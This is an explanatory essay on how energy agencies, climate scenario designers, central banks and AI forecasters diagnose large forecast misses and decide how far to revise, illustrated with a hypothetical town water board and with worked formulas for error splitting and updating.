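# How Forecasting Bodies Revise Their Forecasts After Large Misses

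## What these bodies forecast and what counts as a large miss

A forecasting body is an organisation that publishes estimates of the future on a fairly regular schedule and later replaces them. Governments use these estimates to set interest rates and plan power grids, and companies use them to decide what to build. Some estimates are badly wrong, and some are wrong in the same direction for years. The body then has to work out what went wrong, how far to move its next estimate, and whether to change its method. Energy agencies, the United Nations' climate panel and central banks have all had to do this in public, as have forecasters of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), who are a younger and much looser group.

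### Four kinds of forecaster

The best-known energy agency is the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body in Paris. Its annual *World Energy Outlook*, written mainly for policymakers, sets out several possible futures for the world's energy system. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), a statistical agency inside the Department of Energy, publishes a monthly outlook that runs two years ahead and an annual one that currently runs to 2050. Federal, state and local governments, industry and trade associations use the annual figures for planning, according to the EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026). The agencies' best-known miss is solar power, which grew far faster than successive editions of the IEA's outlook had shown.

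The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published climate research for governments and issues a full set of reports every five to eight years. Utrecht University's *New global emission scenarios* gives 2028 or 2029 as the expected date of the next set. One group of researchers designs possible paths for future emissions, modelling centres around the world calculate the warming that would follow, and the IPCC assesses the results without running climate models itself. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this process took from 2015 to 2020 in the last round, so several of the "future" years had already passed when the climate results came out. The best-known miss here concerns RCP8.5, a path of very high emissions that many readers took for the expected future. The designers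 of its successors now judge it implausible.

Central banks set interest rates to keep inflation near a target. Rate changes take time to work, so the banks need to forecast inflation, growth and unemployment some years ahead. Four times a year, the Bank of England publishes forecasts that extend three years ahead. It uses them to inform its rate-setting committee and to explain the committee's decisions to the public. The best-known miss is failing to forecast the inflation surge of 2021–22. British inflation peaked at 11.1%, more than 8 percentage points above the forecasts made in mid-2021, according to the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026).

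AI forecasting has no central agency or common calendar. Academic groups survey AI researchers every few years, tournament organisers collect and score predictions from experts and experienced amateurs, and small research organisations build their own models. Much of their published work is on AI timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. AI companies, government officials and funders of safety research read these forecasts. In the best-known miss, most of these forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress, for instance on tests of mathematics.

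### Six terms and a town's water

A hypothetical town's water board publishes an outlook every January. In January 2020, it forecasts how much water the town will use in 2025. Its model needs some inputs that the board does not try to predict, such as the price of water and the rule that lets residents water their gardens on any day. The board holds both constant. Inputs that a forecaster takes as given are called **conditioning assumptions**.

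With those inputs, the model gives 50 million litres a day in 2025. This is a **projection**, a model's estimate of what would happen if the stated assumptions held, whether or not anyone expects them to hold. The board's staff think the council will soon restrict garden watering, so they expect 46 million litres a day and are fairly confident of a figure between 43 and 49 million. Their figure is a **forecast**, a statement of what the forecaster expects to happen.

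The board also describes a future in which a factory opens and summers turn hotter, so that the town uses 60 million litres a day, and another in which every house gets a meter and use falls to 38 million. Each is a **scenario**, one of several internally consistent futures, and the board assigns no probability to either. Everything in the January 2020 edition belongs to one **vintage**, and the January 2021 edition is the next. In 2025, the town actually uses 41 million litres a day. This is the **outturn**, the observed value against which people judge the forecast.

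Real publishers use "forecast" and "projection" more loosely. American law requires the EIA to report on energy "trends and forecasts under various assumptions", and the EIA does so by publishing forecasts in its monthly outlook and projections in its annual one. The Bank of England calls its published figures forecasts, but they are partly projections in the water board's sense, because the Bank takes the future path of interest rates from financial markets and assumes that the government will follow its announced tax and spending plans. It accepts that the figures may therefore differ from what its rate-setters think most likely.

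### When "it was only a scenario" is a fair defence

A publisher whose figure turns out to be far from the outcome can reply that it was only a scenario, which nobody at the agency expected to come true. Sometimes this is a good answer. The main case in the EIA's annual outlook assumes that current law will not change, so tax credits for wind and solar power expire in the model on the date set by statute. The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026) explains that the main case underestimated renewable power partly because Congress extended those credits several times. The EIA had stated its assumption in advance, and the main case was still an estimate of what would happen if the credits lapsed.

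The same reply is an evasion when users plan as if the scenario were the likely future and the publisher is content to let them.

By the EIA's own account, readers "frequently misinterpreted and mischaracterized" its main case, then called the Reference case, as the one the agency thought most likely. To prevent this, the EIA writes that the case "should not be regarded as the most likely", and in 2026 it changed the name to Counterfactual Baseline, though its web overview of the same edition still compares the other cases with "the Reference case". The agency's own forecasts stop after two years, so a utility that needs one number for 2040 will not find an EIA forecast for that year and may understandably use the main case instead.

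This defence has two further limits. First, new laws have generally reduced the amount of energy the economy needs, so a case that assumes no change in the law will usually overestimate that amount. The EIA acknowledges this bias, and if it can predict the bias, it could also publish its likely size. Second, the assumption about the law does not explain every miss. In some years American natural gas production exceeded even the case that assumed unusually plentiful supply, because shale gas drillers became more productive than the EIA had allowed for in its model. Forecasting drilling productivity is much closer to an energy agency's job than forecasting what Congress will do.

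The IEA is equally firm that its scenarios are not forecasts. *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), which the IEA published before that year's edition, says that none of the outlook's scenarios is a forecast and warns readers in particular against treating the Current Policies Scenario as "business as usual". That scenario counts only laws already in place and assumes that new technologies spread more slowly than they have in recent years. Readers still describe the scenarios as if they were forecasts. NCEA, an American think tank critical of the agency, writes of scenarios that "underpinned IEA forecasts". Even Evans (2026), in *IEA*, a specialist report on the latest edition for the website Carbon Brief, describes the world as "still on course for at least 2.4C" of warming. The IEA's own *As risks multiply in a world thirsty for energy, diversification and cooperation* calls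 the outlook "the most authoritative global source of energy analysis and projections", and people who hear that will tend to rely on the numbers despite the agency's clear warnings.

RCP8.5 is the hardest case to judge. Researchers published it in 2011 as one of four paths for climate models to run. In it, carbon dioxide emissions triple by 2100 and coal use rises fivefold. According to *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, the designers placed it at about the 90th percentile of the scenarios then available that assumed no climate policy. But many people presented it as the most likely "business as usual" outcome. In *Emissions* (2020), Hausfather and Peters had already asked them to stop.

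It is harder to settle whether the publisher let them, because several groups share the publisher's role. Hausfather and colleagues blame the mistake partly on poor communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. Hausfather called criticism of the "business as usual" reading reasonable, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his view that nobody had intended the scenario that way. That view is hard to reconcile with a 2011 description of RCP8.5, quoted in *Forecasts of the trend in global-mean temperature to 2100* (2020), as a "relatively conservative business as usual case". *The IPCC and the challenge of ex post policy evaluation* (2022) accuses the IPCC of knowing about the objections to its high scenarios and staying "mostly silent". The defence therefore holds for the scenario's design, since a high-end case is useful, but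 not for a decade of studies that treated the high end as the middle of the range.

The confusion arose partly because the scenarios came without probabilities. When they are missing, as *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) points out, one reader may take RCP8.5 for the most likely future and another for an extreme. Van Vuuren and colleagues, who designed the new climate scenarios, still decline to give probabilities because, they say, these would rest on subjective judgements that the field does not share. But they do give some guidance on likelihood. They require every scenario to be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. They also expect people to see the highest and lowest scenarios as less likely than those in between, and they tie a medium scenario to the policies in force in 2025.

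The new set of scenarios leaves out the old high path, RCP8.5. The public had taken that scenario for a forecast, so dropping it could look like admitting an error. In May 2026 President Trump declared that the UN's top climate committee had "just admitted" that RCP8.5 was wrong. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, called the claim false.

### What makes a miss large

Every forecast is off by some amount. A miss counts as large if the actual result falls outside the forecaster's stated range, or if several successive forecasts err in the same direction.

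The water board forecast 46 million litres, with a range of 43 to 49, and the outturn was 41, so the miss was large. One large miss does not show that the board's method is bad. If the board intends its range to contain the outturn nine times in ten, then one outturn in ten should fall outside it even when the board does everything right. A forecaster can also avoid large misses by publishing a very wide range. Many outlooks state no range at all. Readers of the EIA's annual outlook can use the spread between its high and low cases as a rough substitute, which is why the gas figures above are so striking, but the agency has never attached a probability to that spread.

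Checking for repeated errors in the same direction reveals problems that a wide forecast range would hide. The EIA's main case overestimated total American energy use in successive forecasts, while actual use stayed roughly flat from the mid-2000s. The Bank of England has overpredicted unemployment since 2015, but this attracted far less attention than the inflation surge.

Four unrelated errors will all fall on the same side one time in eight by luck alone. Errors in successive vintages are also often related. Suppose the water board always looks five years ahead, and a large factory closes for good in late 2024. That closure alone may make the vintages of 2020 to 2024 all too high, and the board could not have learned from any of those errors before it published the next edition. A run of misses is evidence of a failure to learn only if the later editions came out after the earlier errors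 were visible.

### Three ways to respond

A body that has missed badly can change its numbers, its method or its presentation.

A **number update** feeds new data into an unchanged method. The water board enters the 2025 records into its old model and publishes a lower figure for 2030. The IEA similarly updates its net-zero scenario, which works backwards from the goal of net-zero emissions by 2050. The goal stays fixed, but each year without sufficient cuts adds to the emissions already in the air. The IEA put the scenario's peak warming at just below 1.6°C in the 2024 edition, and Evans reports 1.7°C for the 2026 edition.

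A **method change** alters the model, the assumptions, the weighting of evidence or the forecasting process. The water board might stop assuming that each household's water use stays constant, and project a decline as people replace old washing machines. For its 2026 outlook, the EIA changed how its electricity model groups the hours of the year so that the model represents hourly variation in wind and solar output more accurately.

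A change in presentation alters what readers see without changing the calculation, for example by adding a range, renaming a case or dropping a scenario. The EIA's renaming of its Reference case is a clear example, because the agency says it builds the case exactly as before.

Readers can easily mistake a change in which scenarios an agency publishes for a revision of its forecast. In 2025 the IEA brought back its Current Policies Scenario, last published in 2019, which showed oil demand rising to 113 million barrels a day by 2050. Dourian, in *IEA Outlook Revives Oil Demand Growth Debate Amid Rising Energy Security Risks*, compares this with the 2019 version, which had demand at 121 million barrels a day by 2040, so the new scenario was a substantial cut. Many analysts and journalists instead compared it with the previous year's main scenario, in which demand peaked by 2030, and concluded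 that the agency had reversed its view.

The size of a revision can also be wrong. **Under-correction** means revising by too little, so that later errors keep the same sign. If the water board trims its figures after 2025 and the town goes on using less than each new edition shows, the board has under-corrected. **Over-correction** means revising by too much, so that later errors tend to have the opposite sign. If the board instead cuts its figures sharply and the town then uses more than expected year after year, the board has over-corrected. One later error is not enough to identify either problem, since any single year can be unusual.

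A small revision can be the right response to a large miss. If the town used little water in 2025 because of one very wet summer, the board should barely change its forecast, but if the cause was the factory closing for good, the old figures are no longer a useful guide. A lasting change like this in the process being forecast is called a **structural break**. In the first year, the meter readings may look the same as they would after a wet summer.

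## Finding out why a forecast failed

The water board can at least find out how much of its error came from its inputs by rerunning the old model with their actual values.

### Splitting the error

A forecasting model is a rule, f, that turns inputs, x, into a number. If the error is the outturn minus the model's figure, it splits into two parts:

outturn − f(assumed x) = [f(actual x) − f(assumed x)] + [outturn − f(actual x)]

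The first bracket is the error from wrong inputs, measured by how much the model's output changes when the forecaster replaces the assumed inputs with the actual ones. The second bracket is the error that remains when the inputs are right. It comes from a faulty model or from chance, such as a wet summer, and the forecaster cannot separate the two using a single year's figures.

The water board's model projected demand of 50 million litres a day for 2025, assuming that the price of water and the garden-watering rule would not change. Suppose the council restricted watering in 2022 and the price rose. Rerunning the old model with both changes gives 44 million. Actual demand was 41 million, so the projection was 9 million too high. Wrong inputs account for 6 million of that, and errors in the model or chance account for the other 3 million.

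Human judgement can add to the error or reduce it. The board's staff expected a watering restriction and published 46 million instead of 50 million, which cut the error from 9 million to 5 million. But Agovic (2026), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Energy Forecasting*, examined 20 years of the EIA's monthly forecasts and found persistent anchoring, which means staying too close to an earlier figure, in the electricity price forecasts. The oil price forecasts were slow to move.

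The outturn can change too. If an engineer later finds that a faulty meter missed 1 million litres a day, the 2025 outturn becomes 42 million and the unexplained part of the error falls from 3 million to 2 million, without any change to the model. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, measured this effect in the EIA's annual outlooks. Each edition has to estimate figures for the year just ended because data collection is incomplete. For natural gas consumption, the errors in that estimate had a standard deviation (a measure of typical size) of 2.1%, compared with 4.2% for the year of publication.

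Dividing the input error among several inputs is harder. Suppose the watering restriction alone would lower the model's figure by 4 million litres and the price rise alone by 3 million. Together they lower it by only 6 million, because people who cannot water their gardens have less water use left to cut when the price rises. The price rise accounts for 3 million litres if the board enters it first and 2 million if it enters it second. Anyone who blames a miss on one input therefore needs to state the order in which the inputs were entered.

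### What old climate projections got wrong

Climate projections suit this kind of test because different people usually supply the inputs and the model. The main input is forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance caused by greenhouse gases and other factors, measured in watts per square metre. The climate model calculates the warming that results from this forcing. The economist McKitrick (2020), who has criticised climate models, divides projections the same way and notes that the emission forecasts come from outside the climate model.

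*Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the oldest from 1970, with observations. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to 2017, or to the projection's end if that came sooner. Ten of the 17 matched the observed warming over time, four had too much warming, and three had too little.

The researchers then asked how much warming each model produced for a given amount of forcing:

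implied response = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, in watts per square metre, so the result is the short-run warming a doubling would cause. On this measure, 14 of the 17 projections matched.

A "match" here means that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between projection and observation included zero, so noisy data make a match more likely. The projection in the UN climate panel's 2001 report matched, but its skill score on the second measure could have been anywhere from −0.13 to 0.98, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change.

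The best-known case is the global warming projection that James Hansen of NASA and his co-authors published in 1988. Its middle scenario, which they called perhaps the most plausible, had about 54% more warming than later occurred. Forcing in that scenario rose 27% faster than the best estimate of actual forcing, mainly because they expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of gases that includes older refrigerants. The model also warmed about 21% too much per unit of forcing (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the uncertainty of the observations. Some of this difference may arise because the models report air temperature everywhere, while the observed records use water temperature over the oceans, which rises a little more slowly.

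The split affects how much to revise the model. If Hansen had adjusted the model's response until it reproduced the observed warming under his own forcing, he would have cut it by about 35%, while the evidence supported a cut of 17% at most, and perhaps none. The excess would have compensated for his mistake about gases.

Errors can also cancel, and a body that examines only its misses will not find the ones that do. Several models from the 1970s ignored the heat that the oceans slowly absorb and assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to new forcing at once. On its own, this would have made them warm too much. But they also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low, and four of them still produced about the right temperatures. One, from 1970, matched observed warming closely, but no longer did once Hausfather and colleagues accounted for its forcing.

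### The energy agency's record

The EIA periodically publishes a Retrospective that compares its annual outlooks with what actually happened. The March 2026 edition covers outlooks back to 2005. The last column of this table applies the split to the agency's explanations.

| Quantity | Outturn against projections | EIA's main explanations | Likely source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas production | Higher, in some years above even the high-supply case | Shale drilling became far more productive | Model |
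| Crude oil production | Higher, and growth was faster than even the high-supply cases allowed | Better drilling; repeal of export restrictions in 2015 | Model and law |
| Coal use | Lower, including in most side cases | Cheap gas; later, environmental rules | The gas error and law |
| Wind and solar generation | Higher from the 2010s | Falling costs; extended tax credits; state rules | Model and law |
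| Total energy use | Lower | New efficiency rules; the 2008 financial crisis; the pandemic | Mostly inputs |

In *What we're looking for in the new Annual Energy Outlook*, an article for the policy group Climate Leadership Council, Nystrom (2025) reports that American gas production doubled between 2006 and 2024, although successive editions of the Outlook had projected stable or falling output. Coal-fired generation, which successive editions also projected would stay roughly stable, fell by 68% over the same years.

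The errors were not independent. Cheap shale gas displaced coal in power stations, so part of the coal error came from the gas error. Electricity prices stayed close to the projections, partly because errors cancelled. Gas and renewable power cost less than the agency had expected, which offset the higher capital and compliance costs it had built in. As with the 1970s climate models, an accurate result did not mean that every part of the model was right.

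The Retrospective explains the gaps in words and does not rerun the old models with actual inputs. It therefore shows that both tax credits and falling costs raised solar output above the projections, but not how much each contributed. Those two causes call for different revisions. If costs fell faster than expected, the agency needs a better cost model, while the effect of the tax credits suggests it may need to reconsider how its projections treat law.

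### How unchanged law creates a bias

The agency's rule is to assume that the laws in force on a cut-off date will not change, so any tax credit with an expiry date ends on schedule. In the mid-2010s, the main tax credits for wind and solar projects were usually due to expire within a year or two. Without the credits, new wind and solar plants lost money in the model, so the model added almost none. Nystrom shows that projected wind and solar output rose briefly and then went flat in every edition from 2010 to 2015. Congress kept extending the credits and developers kept building, but the next edition would again assume that the credits would expire, just at a later date.

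The EIA's *Summary of Legislation and Regulations Included in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) lists four laws that set different end dates for the tax credit for household solar panels. Under a 2016 act, the credit would have ended after 2021. A 2021 act moved the end to 2023, and the Inflation Reduction Act moved it to 2034. In July 2025, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act ended the credit after 2025. An outlook based on either of the first two acts had the credit ending too early. Those based on the Inflation Reduction Act, including the 2025 edition, had it ending nine years too late.

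So the rule creates errors whose direction depends on what Congress does next. For years Congress extended the credits and the agency underestimated renewables, which made the bias look permanent. The 2020 to 2023 editions then overestimated wind and solar, even before Congress cut the credits. Nystrom attributes the overestimates to pandemic delays and long waits for grid connections. If the agency had added a fixed upward correction in 2020 to offset its earlier errors, the later ones would have been worse.

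The 2026 outlook contains a recent example. The EIA published it on April 8, 2026, with a cut-off date of December 2025. On February 12, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eliminated all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, according to its *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026). J. J. Keller's *EPA reverses Endangerment Finding, scraps GHG emission standards for vehicles* (2026) gives April 20 as the effective date. The outlook's main case still includes the standards, which greatly affect the results. The EIA projects that electric cars will make up 40% to 46% of cars and other light vehicles on the road in 2050 in cases with the latest standards, and about 18% in cases without them.

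Readers who want a projection under the new rules can use a side case that removes the vehicle standards for 2027 onwards. The EIA warns that its choice of policy cases implies no view on how likely a legal change is, but this change was already final when the outlook was published.

### A rebuilt model and a new name

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) published no annual outlook in 2024 and used the time to rebuild its model. EIA staff members Namovicz and Taber (2023) had written in *Annual Energy Outlook 2025 Model Enhancements for the Power Sector* that the pressures of annual publication "work against the necessary enhancements". The EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2025 Model Development* (2025) describes three new modules, for hydrogen, carbon capture, and oil and gas supply. The oil and gas module replaced an older one in an area where the agency had made some of its largest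 errors. The other two prepared the model for technologies that had barely figured in those errors, so the rebuild was only partly a response to past misses.

A new model also makes revisions harder to interpret. The 2026 edition projects less wind and solar power and more gas in the long run than the 2025 edition did. *AEO 2026 shows the growing importance of electricity affordability across the economy* (2026), by the consultancy Synapse Energy, cites the end of tax incentives and a shift in relative costs as reasons. But the EIA also changed how its electricity model groups hours, which made solar plants less profitable in the model. The agency could separate the effects of the change in law from those of the change in method by running the new model under the old laws and publishing the result.

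The main case's new name, Counterfactual Baseline, disclaims the bias without correcting it, since only the label changed.

There is a good argument for keeping the case as it is, because the agency uses it as a control. To estimate the effect of the vehicle standards, the agency runs the model with and without them and subtracts one result from the other. In the run without them, the country uses 3 million more barrels of liquid fuel a day in 2050. If both runs overestimate the growth in travel by a similar amount, much of that error cancels out. A statistical agency inside the government also has reason not to predict what Congress will do.

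This defence works for differences between cases, but not for a utility planning for 2040, because any single figure still contains the whole bias. The agency could keep its control case and also publish a second one that extends the expiring credits Congress has usually extended. Or it could publish the size of its past errors next to each new projection.

### Turning past errors into error bands

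Kaack and colleagues tested the second option on 18 quantities from the annual outlook, including oil prices, coal production and electricity sales. The result is an empirical prediction interval, a range around a forecast that comes from the forecaster's own record. The method has four steps:

1. Collect past projections and their outturns.
2. Calculate each percentage error, and group the errors by how many years ahead the projection looked.
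3. Find the spread of the errors in each group.
4. Put that spread around the new projection for the same number of years ahead.

The simplest version uses a normal distribution (the bell curve) centred on the new projection, with the same standard deviation as the past errors. For natural gas production ten years ahead, that standard deviation was 12.9%. A projection of 100 units has a band from about 89 to 115, which should contain the actual figure about two-thirds of the time if the errors follow the curve.

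A price can triple but cannot fall by more than 100%, so the researchers measured price errors on a different scale, the logarithm of the ratio between projected and actual prices. For inflation-adjusted gas prices five years ahead, the standard deviation on this scale was 0.586. For a projected price of $5, a band of one standard deviation either side runs from $5 × e^(−0.586) to $5 × e^(0.586), or about $2.80 to $9.00. In most cases of the 2026 outlook, the gas price stays between $5 and $6 through the early 2030s.

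To test the method fairly, the researchers started with errors known by 2002 and built bands for the editions from 2003 to 2014. They compared these bands with the range between the agency's highest and lowest cases, using a score that penalises a band both for missing the outturn and for being too wide. The best error-based method beat the agency's cases for all 18 quantities, and the simple bell curve was the best method for nine of them. On average, the agency's range contained the outturn only 14% of the time, so anyone who had used it as an error band would have been far too confident. The range is narrow because most of the side cases change only one or a few assumptions.

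Correcting the agency's main case for past bias, by shifting it by its median past error, made it less accurate for 16 of the 18 quantities. Repeating the latest known value was more accurate than the main case for 10 quantities, though the researchers attributed this to changes of trend in that decade. Past errors were therefore a better guide to the size of the next error than to its direction. This supports the agency's decision not to add a standard correction, but it does not justify publishing projections without an error band.

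The test used a small sample of about 30 editions, with only five outturns for the longest ranges in the main comparison. The score ranks the methods against each other, but it does not show whether a band meant to contain two in three outturns does so. The method also assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which is less safe now that the agency has replaced much of its model.

Agovic found that, for the agency's monthly forecasts, error bands based on a bell curve understated the chance of extreme price spikes, and that bands based on the actual pattern of past errors generally did better. The same study found that the monthly forecasts consistently overestimated solar capacity, although the annual outlook had underestimated solar power for years. An error band for one of the agency's products may therefore be wrong for another.

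### When everything counts as an input

Splitting a miss into input error and model error can excuse almost any forecast, because the forecaster decides what counts as an input. Estimating shale productivity is part of what a gas supply model is for, but productivity can also be classed as an input. The EIA says that it rose "beyond modeled assumptions", and the agency's side cases raise or lower it by 50%, just as other cases vary economic growth. If productivity is an input, the error in it doesn't count against the model. If a forecaster treated every number inside the model this way, f(actual x) could always be made to equal the outturn, and no miss could be attributed to the model.

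Sometimes nobody knows the actual input precisely. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, notes that the true forcing remains uncertain, mostly because of aerosols, fine particles from pollution. An evaluator could make a model look better or worse by choosing a different value within the range. Hausfather and colleagues reduced this problem by using 1,000 estimates of forcing instead of one.

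The correction can also fail, because it assumes that warming keeps pace with forcing. Hansen's 1988 paper included a low scenario in which forcing stopped rising after 2000. Because the oceans respond slowly, the planet would keep warming for a while, and the ratio of warming to forcing would rise. The model failed the test in this scenario after passing it in the other two. Its physics was the same in all three, so the assumption was at fault.

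Correctly tracing a miss to wrong inputs does not make the forecast more useful to the people who relied on it. Climate modellers can reasonably leave emissions to others, but most of the old projections overestimated future carbon dioxide, in some cases assuming that concentrations would rise up to twice as fast as they did. Whoever chose those inputs made a forecasting error, and made it repeatedly. Forecasters can more reasonably blame an input if they named it in advance, as the Bank of England does with the interest rate path it takes from financial markets. But if the same input is wrong in the same direction in edition after edition, the forecaster also needs to revise the choice of that input.

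## How far one miss should move a forecast

A forecaster who has traced a miss to its cause still has to decide how much of the gap to close. The standard rule weights the old estimate and the new observation by their precision, so the less certain of the two counts for less:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (observation − old estimate)

K = old variance ÷ (old variance + observation variance)

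Variance is the square of the standard deviation. As K rises from near 0 to near 1, the revised forecast goes from almost unchanged to roughly equal to the new observation.

Suppose the water board's staff believe that the number of rainwater tanks in the town is growing by 15% a year, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. They survey a few streets and find growth of 35%. The survey is small, so its standard deviation is 10 points. K is 25 ÷ (25 + 100), or 0.2, so the estimate moves one-fifth of the way towards 35%, to 19%.

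Now suppose the council has just begun to subsidise tanks, so the old growth rate may no longer apply. The staff raise the standard deviation of their old estimate to 15 points. K rises to 225 ÷ (225 + 100), or about 0.69, and the same survey moves the estimate to about 29%. Two colleagues who agree about the survey but argue over 19% and 29% disagree about the chance of a structural break.

One survey does little to settle that disagreement. Suppose one colleague gave a break a 10% chance before the survey and the other gave it 50%. A result of 35% is about 1.7 times as likely under the wider estimate as under the narrower one, so they should raise those chances to about 16% and 62%. Weighting 19% and 29% by the new chances gives estimates of roughly 20.5% for the first colleague and 25% for the second. Most of the remaining gap comes from what they believed before the survey.

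The rule also depends on an accurate figure for the old forecast's uncertainty, which forecasters tend to understate, as with the EIA's narrow range of cases. If the board's true standard deviation was 10 points instead of 5, K should have been 0.5 and the estimate should have moved to 25%. A body that is overconfident about its old forecast will therefore under-correct even if it applies the formula perfectly. It can estimate the old variance better from its own past errors than from its staff's confidence.

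### When the level shifts and the theory survives

A large miss does not necessarily mean the theory behind a model is wrong. If a factory closes, a water board's model may still correctly describe how households respond to prices and hot weather, but every forecast will be too high by the amount of water the factory used.

Forecasters often add the latest error to all their future figures, a step called an intercept correction. With the actual inputs for 2025, the board's model gave 44 million litres a day, but actual demand was 41 million. Suppose the model now gives 44.5, 45 and 45.5 million for the next three years. Subtracting the 3 million overestimate from each gives 41.5, 42 and 42.5 million. The correction lowers every forecast but leaves the growth between them unchanged, at half a million litres a day each year.

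If a wet summer caused the miss, correcting for it carries that year's random variation into every later forecast. Suppose random variation in demand has a standard deviation of 2 million litres (a variance of 4) and is unrelated from year to year. With no lasting shift, the average squared error is 4 if the board leaves the model alone and 8 if it corrects in full, because the error then includes two years' random variation. With a lasting shift of 3 million litres, the average squared error is 13 (9 + 4) without the correction and still 8 with it. Full correction reduces the average squared error only when the lasting shift is larger than the standard deviation of the random variation. A forecaster who cannot tell whether a miss came from random variation or a lasting shift should correct by part of the error, and K gives the size of that part.

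An intercept correction also fails when the slope has changed. If households are using less water each year, the corrected forecast starts at the right level but then drifts too high, and the board has to subtract a new error every January. Energy agencies had this trouble when they kept resetting the starting point of their solar power projections but left the trend too flat.

The econometricians Hendry and Mizon (2001) warn in *Forecasting in the Presence of Structural Breaks and Policy Regime Shifts* that when no model matches the real process, mechanical devices such as intercept corrections may give the best forecasts available but need not have any implications for policy. The board could forecast well for years by adding last year's error and still not know what a price rise would do. It would need to keep its causal model for that question, even while the corrected forecasts were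 more accurate than the model's.

Some models do especially badly after a break because they assume that the economy returns to a long-run average. If that average has fallen, such a model will forecast a recovery to the old level every year, even after the same forecast has repeatedly been wrong.

### Testing a run of revisions

Economists have devised several ways to check whether a forecasting body's successive revisions were the right size. They study the revisions because outsiders cannot see how much weight the body gave to its last miss.

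One check for under-correction uses only a body's revisions. If a forecast already contains all the information available, nobody should be able to predict the next revision from the last one. A body that cuts its forecast in January and predictably cuts it again in July should have made both cuts in January. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) applied this idea to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. In 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones, which is the pattern of under-correction. The test doesn't require actual outcomes, so it works on forecasts for 2050 as well as for next year. But it can miss under-correction by a body that leaves its forecast unchanged for years and then makes one big cut, because most of its revisions are zero.

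The second check compares revisions with the errors that follow them:

outturn − new forecast = a + b × (new forecast − old forecast)

A positive b means that revisions tended to be too small, with the outturn higher still after an upward revision, and a negative b means that they tended to overshoot. For a forecaster who always moves a fixed share, s, of the justified distance, b equals (1 − s) ÷ s. Moving half as far as the evidence warrants gives a b of 1, while moving 25% too far gives −0.2. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (Coibion and Gorodnichenko, 2015) applied this approach to American and international surveys, including surveys of professional forecasters, and found widespread signs of sluggish updating.

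An average forecast can under-react to news even when every forecaster in it reacts correctly. If ten forecasters each see a different piece of news and weight it correctly, their average will still move less than it would if they pooled what they knew. Bordalo and colleagues reported in 2020 that individual professional forecasters mostly over-react, even where the average under-reacts. But the economist Jeff Fuhrer found that individuals significantly under-reacted to new information in two surveys of professional forecasters and one of consumers. Whether individuals over-react or under-react is still an open question, and it matters more here than the result for averages because an energy agency or a central bank publishes a single forecast, not an average of many.

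Forecasts of whether something will happen allow a third check. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) start from the idea that a rational person who changes their mind should, on average, become more certain. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the person is sure. If the person updates correctly, the average movement must equal the average fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of news arrives.

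Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 30% chance, then 15%, then 40%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.15² + 0.25², or 0.085. The forecaster ends up less certain than at the start, as uncertainty rises from 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, so the reduction in uncertainty is −0.03.

A single path proves almost nothing, because movement and initial uncertainty only have to match on average. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and hopes for two heads. The chance starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands heads and the second tails, the chance goes to 50% and then to 0%, a movement of 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the movement is only 1/16. The person updates perfectly in both cases, and the average movement across all four possible results is exactly 3/16.

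A single path is strong evidence that a forecaster is irrational only if it is extreme. For a belief that starts at 30%, a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 4.2, about fifty times the movement in the example. Augenblick and Rabin recommend a total movement of at least 3 across all the paths in the data for the ordinary version of their test, which would take about 35 paths like the one in the example. They also show that no single path can prove a forecaster moved too little, since some rational people learn in tiny steps.

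The test does not work on a single number, such as a growth rate or a date, unless the forecaster also gives its uncertainty. An expected value can swing widely and often if the forecaster thinks the possible outcomes are far enough apart. We can't tell whether a jump of several years in an AI timeline is too big or too small without knowing how uncertain the earlier date was. This is another drawback of publishing projections without ranges.

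### Do good forecasters take small steps?

The best evidence on how skilled forecasters update comes from a forecasting tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 participants and 481 questions, mostly about world politics. They scored each yes-or-no forecast with the Brier score, which is 2 × (1 − p)², where p is the probability the person assigned to the correct answer. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.5.

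People who updated often and in small steps scored 0.29 on average, compared with 0.43 for those who updated rarely and in large steps. The average participant made two forecasts per question and changed their forecast by 20 percentage points at a time. The top 2%, whom the organisers called "superforecasters" and put into teams, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

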